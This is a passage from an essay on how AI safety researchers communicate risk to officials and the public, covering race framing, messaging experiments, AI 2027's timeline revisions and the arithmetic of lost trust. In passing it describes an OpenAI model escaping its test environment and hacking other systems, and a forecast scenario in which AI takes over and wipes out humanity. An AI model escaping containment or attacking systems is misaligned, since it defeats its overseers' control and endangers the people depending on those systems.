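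The race can also be used as a reason to fund safety research. Egan and Michaels (2025) subtitled their report for the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, *Managing AI Risks to Drive American Leadership*. CSIS lists interpretability among the subjects that companies neglect and that the government should fund to stay ahead. Officials in Washington may find this argument more persuasive than a warning, though no known budget decision cites it.

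### Talks between rivals

The belief that AI is dangerous does not always lead to a race. In March 2025 Schmidt, who had chaired the commission that wanted $32 billion, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They argued against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because China might sabotage it rather than fall permanently behind.

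American and Chinese leaders have also treated some of the risks as shared. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Three days later, the US-China commission called for its Manhattan Project. In September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported.

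Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in November that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

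These agreements have little substance, and none is known to have brought any money for safety research. They did not end talk of a race either. Garbarino and Moolenaar published their appeal hours after Trump returned from Shenzhen, where he had struck what The Jerusalem Post called a "notably warm tone" towards China. Better relations with China also cannot explain why Congress refused the $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI office, because the House had signalled before the September summit that it would not provide the money.

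## What should safety researchers take from this when they speak in public?

Safety researchers have good reasons to state severe risks plainly, but judging by past cases, they have little reason to expect public funding in return. Rishi Sunak quoted the extinction statement when he announced Britain's institute, but the same statement led to almost no funding in Washington. Recent experiments on audiences don't settle whether such statements raise funding, because most measured people's worries or their support for regulation. Researchers have more control over whether people keep trusting them than over funding. Giving probabilities and publishing revisions should help maintain that trust, although one well-known forecast met a hostile reception despite including both.

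### What to say, and whether to give a date

Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has warned about very capable AI for about two decades. He favours stating the worst risk plainly. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One argument for this approach is that it can persuade people new to the subject, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found with a Harvard audience. Another is honesty, because a researcher who fears extinction but talks to a minister only about biased hiring software is leaving out the main reason for the meeting, and the minister may find out.

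In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend talking about harms people can already see, such as lost jobs and chatbots that hurt children. They take the risk of extinction seriously, but they think most people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their lives. They hope concern about everyday harms will create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks.

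In 2023, the editors of Nature recommended much the same subjects for nearly the opposite reason. They thought talk of doomsday hindered serious discussion of actual risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on assessing extreme risks, quotes their editorial: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

A researcher could also combine the approaches. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a report by the consultancy Engagious, sets out a message that opens with jobs, privacy and harm to children. The message then describes an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and only after that raises the possibility of catastrophe. It ends with specific requests, such as government testing and a "kill switch", whereas the 2023 extinction statement made no specific requests.

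Researchers also disagree about dates. Yudkowsky usually declines to name a year, which protects him from missing a deadline, although a speaker who sounds urgent enough implies a date anyway. The Lighthill report counted failed predictions against the people who made them, which gives researchers another reason to be wary of dates.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, takes the other side. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague" and wrote a detailed scenario with numbers that readers could check. His colleague Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they didn't think any good scenario had followed events all the way through.

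Kokotajlo had some reason to think that dates could win trust as well as lose it. In 2021 he had published a forecast of the years up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, it read four years later like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", and OpenAI hired him a year after he wrote it. (Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is also one of the authors of *AI 2027*.)

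*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that forecasters should define their terms more clearly and include predictions for earlier dates, so people can check them along the way. Redwood Research, the AI safety group that published it, gave Anthropic's prediction only about a 6% chance of coming true, but still thought the company deserved some credit for making one.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

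Some critics fear that warnings about extinction make people care less about the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. Across the three experiments, people rated what AI was capable of, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

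Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effects on concern about immediate harms were inconsistent:

| What people rated about immediate harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
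| How likely they were | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How much they would matter | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the 0.18-point rise was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The 0.42-point fall, the only result that looks like distraction, narrowly missed significance. It was about 5% of its scale, close to the 7% for the 0.28-point rise. But the fall did not appear again in the third experiment, which had more participants. In all groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

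This is good evidence against a large distraction effect on individuals, at least shortly after they read a headline. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

Officials have limited time and money, so they could neglect present harms even if the public does not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens to funding or to regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction argument largely unsupported in policy too, because attention to immediate harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown. Britain may be a partial exception, since its institute stopped working on bias in 2025 but kept working on catastrophic risks. American hostility to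 the older agenda may explain that choice better than talk of extinction does.

### Which messages persuade people?

Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Soares ran their survey at a public event in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and Kestin then questioned him for about 35, drawing out his case and raising objections. They asked the audience the same questions before and after. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went largely unimpeded.

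Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 points among those who had known a little about the subject and by 3 among those who had known a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about the end of humanity. Their median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% median that AI researchers gave when asked a similar question in 2023. The survey had no control group and no follow-up weeks later, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. The results suggest that a plain warning can persuade interested newcomers for at least an evening.

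Trippenbach and colleagues got a less encouraging result from the general public. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best and messages about children also did well, while messages about existential risk came last overall. Warnings about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

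This method ranks messages against one another, but it can't show that the top-ranked message would get anyone to act. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely saw this as a political problem. They thought it was up to them to retrain.

An experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang raises further doubts about the jobs message. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), they surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace many kinds of workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no date. The forecasts barely changed support for the government actions listed, which included more funding for AI research. Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about losing jobs, perhaps because people found it more believable. So giving an alarming date did very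 little to win support, though the question was about AI research in general rather than safety research.

A positive message was more effective in another experiment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive message increased support for government subsidies for adopting AI-enabled technology and reduced support for regulation. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a statement about AI can make people more willing to spend public money, although the subsidies were for adoption, not research.

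*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey experiment in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants compared policies that differed in several ways at once, which let the researchers work out how much each feature mattered. In every country, people generally put safety before innovation and preferred public oversight to self-regulation by companies. But the experiment measured attitudes to regulation, and a voter can favour strict rules without wanting to pay for research.

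None of these experiments tested whether speakers lose trust when they admit they are unsure. This is a serious gap, because the usual advice to forecasters assumes that candour does them little harm.

The participants in the experiments were also the wrong audience for a researcher who wants a grant programme. For most of AI's history, a few officials decided how much to spend, and they often heard the decisive arguments in private. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that institutions and elites mostly determine policy on issues the public considers a low priority, such as AI. A researcher may therefore do more for a research budget by talking to a minister's adviser than by using a well-tested slogan. Public support matters more to campaigners for laws that companies oppose.

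The record also doesn't show that honesty helps researchers win funding. Robert Cooper won support for Strategic Computing by warning Congress about Japan, although he didn't believe that Japan was ahead. Safety researchers still have reason to be honest, because they are asking governments to trust their judgement about dangers that officials can't easily assess, and they will probably have to ask again.

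### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes a superintelligence, far beyond human ability, by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity around 2030.

"AI 2027" gave 2027 as the single most likely year for these developments, which doesn't mean they would probably happen by then. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AI has arrived doesn't pass 50% until 2029, which is the median.

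AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks. The table's last row is approximate and uses the shift of about a year and a half in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

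| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that he now expected AGI "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, had called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science". In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he treated Kokotajlo's statement as a collapse and wrote that AGI would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser, was angry and felt he had been "sold a bill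 of goods". Marcus was not a neutral witness, but an official who had taken the title "AI 2027" as a prediction could well have felt that way.

The press noticed in January 2026, with headlines such as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told the newspaper that many others had also pushed their predicted dates later as they realised "how jagged AI performance is".

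Kokotajlo's group complained that several newspapers had exaggerated the change in its forecast by comparing the year it had once considered most likely with its new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved by less than three years. Some articles implied that the group had once been certain about 2027. The Independent reported that the group's model now put fully autonomous coding in the 2030s. The group said that the model's website showed Lifland's assumptions by default, and that newspapers had mistaken the result for Kokotajlo's view. It admitted that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

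Then the forecasts moved the other way. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the AI Futures Project put it at 70% to 90%. The group also reported which forecasts had failed, including one that the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026.

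In November METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI would probably be able to replace a leading company's human researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Nine days later, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) told readers of an American government technology magazine that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

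Marcus had therefore declared the scenario wrong too early, though it may still turn out to be wrong. The group's published record shows how its views changed and why, which is more than Simon, Newell or Dostert offered. But few people read the record, and many more saw the title, which was too short to include a median. The group could have avoided some of the trouble by giving the median and a range from the start, and by using the same measure in every announcement.

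### How much trust should a failed warning cost?

Suppose a listener is 50% sure that a speaker is reliable. The speaker says there is a 10% risk of a disaster this year, and nothing happens. If the speaker is reliable, the risk really was 10% and a quiet year had a 90% chance. If the speaker is unreliable and the danger was imaginary, a quiet year was certain. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the listener's new level of trust:

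(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47

So trust should fall by only about three points, to 47%.

Now suppose the speaker had said that the disaster would happen. Assume that reliable speakers are right about such things 90% of the time and unreliable ones 10% of the time. A quiet year then had a 10% chance if the speaker was reliable and a 90% chance if not:

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10

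Trust in this speaker falls from 50% to 10% when the predicted disaster doesn't happen. It would have risen to 90% if the disaster had happened, which may be why confident forecasts tempt people. But a speaker who correctly predicted extinction would not gain that trust, because there would be no survivors.

Careful warnings also lose trust if a speaker keeps repeating them. If the speaker warns every year of a separate 10% risk, and ten years pass without the event, trust should fall to about 26%. The researcher can't fairly blame that drop on the public misunderstanding probability.

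Real audiences may not reason this way. Many people will remember a 10% risk as a prediction, much as newspapers turned a most likely year into a firm date. Listeners may also judge a whole field by its boldest member. Lighthill reported that failed predictions had embarrassed AI researchers who had never believed them. Listeners who suspect that the speaker profits from alarm may also give little weight to the stated probability.

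### Who gains from a warning?

Marcus called *AI 2027* "practically marketing materials for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic", because investors who believe AGI is imminent will pay more for a share of it. *AI 2027* says its goal was accuracy, and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in a public dispute. Those facts are a good answer to a charge of bad faith, but a sincere warning can still help a company raise money. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility may have helped DARPA in a similar way in the 1980s. Marcus doesn't name an investor whom the scenario persuaded, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

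Other critics think warnings are a bid for rules that favour large firms, which can afford safety tests and lawyers more easily than small ones. David Sacks made this charge against Dario Amodei's plan in 2026. Whether the charge is right depends on the rule. Amodei's plan was for frontier companies, so it would not burden a small start-up directly, but it could still make it harder for a new company to catch up with Anthropic. Researchers can weaken both charges by saying who pays them and by supporting some measures that their employers or donors would dislike.

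Officials may also accept a warning and draw the opposite conclusion from it. Marcus notes that Vice-President JD Vance had mentioned *AI 2027*. *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a post on the LessWrong forum, reproduces Vance's answer to an interviewer who asked about pausing AI development. Vance said he didn't know, and asked whether China would pause too. The post also quotes a critic who says that if *AI 2027* was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, it "appears to have failed completely". Vance might have given the same answer without reading it. Still, a researcher who tells a minister how powerful AI could become should have a specific request ready and be able to explain why it makes sense even if China does nothing.

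### Where the old cases stop applying

When a single ARPA office paid for most American AI research, a few disappointed officials could do the field great harm. Private funding is now much larger than public research budgets. According to AI Futures Project, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code alone had annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion by early February 2026. That is about three-quarters of what American civilian agencies spent on AI research in 2025.

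A loss of official confidence would therefore hurt AI as a whole much less than it once did. It could still seriously damage safety research outside the companies, which relies more on governments and charities. In the old cases, broken promises threatened funding for the people building AI. If today's warnings lose credibility, the independent researchers who check the builders' work may lose their funding, even though the builders will probably keep theirs.

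Researchers can also lose trust by saying "not for decades" to sound sober. The best-known failed forecasts in AI's first decades gave dates that were too early, which made later dates seem cautious. But many of the capabilities that earlier researchers promised have since arrived, and recent forecasts have often been too late. Kestin and Soares note that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had expected. In 2022 Lifland said he had "badly underestimated" progress on two standard tests, and he moved his median for AGI from 2060 to about 2050.

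A successful warning of danger may also look false, because its purpose is to get people to prevent what it describes. Dostert's forecast did not have this problem, because people's response to it would not change whether the Georgetown translation system could translate Russian. In August 2026 AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slow development and the predicted systems do not appear in 2027, that will not show that the forecast was wrong.

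In the trust example, suppose everyone knows that the government acted on the warning and removed the danger. The year would then be quiet whether or not the speaker was reliable, so the listener's trust should stay at 50%. But nobody can see what would have happened if the government had not acted, so critics can point to the quiet year while the researcher has to argue about a disaster that did not happen.

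Researchers can make that argument easier by writing down beforehand what they expect if nobody acts and which signs should appear first. Intermediate predictions, which Redwood has requested, would help. If researchers predict that a model will be able to break into a company's network by a certain date, a government institute can test the claim safely, and the result will still count as evidence even if later precautions prevent a real attack.
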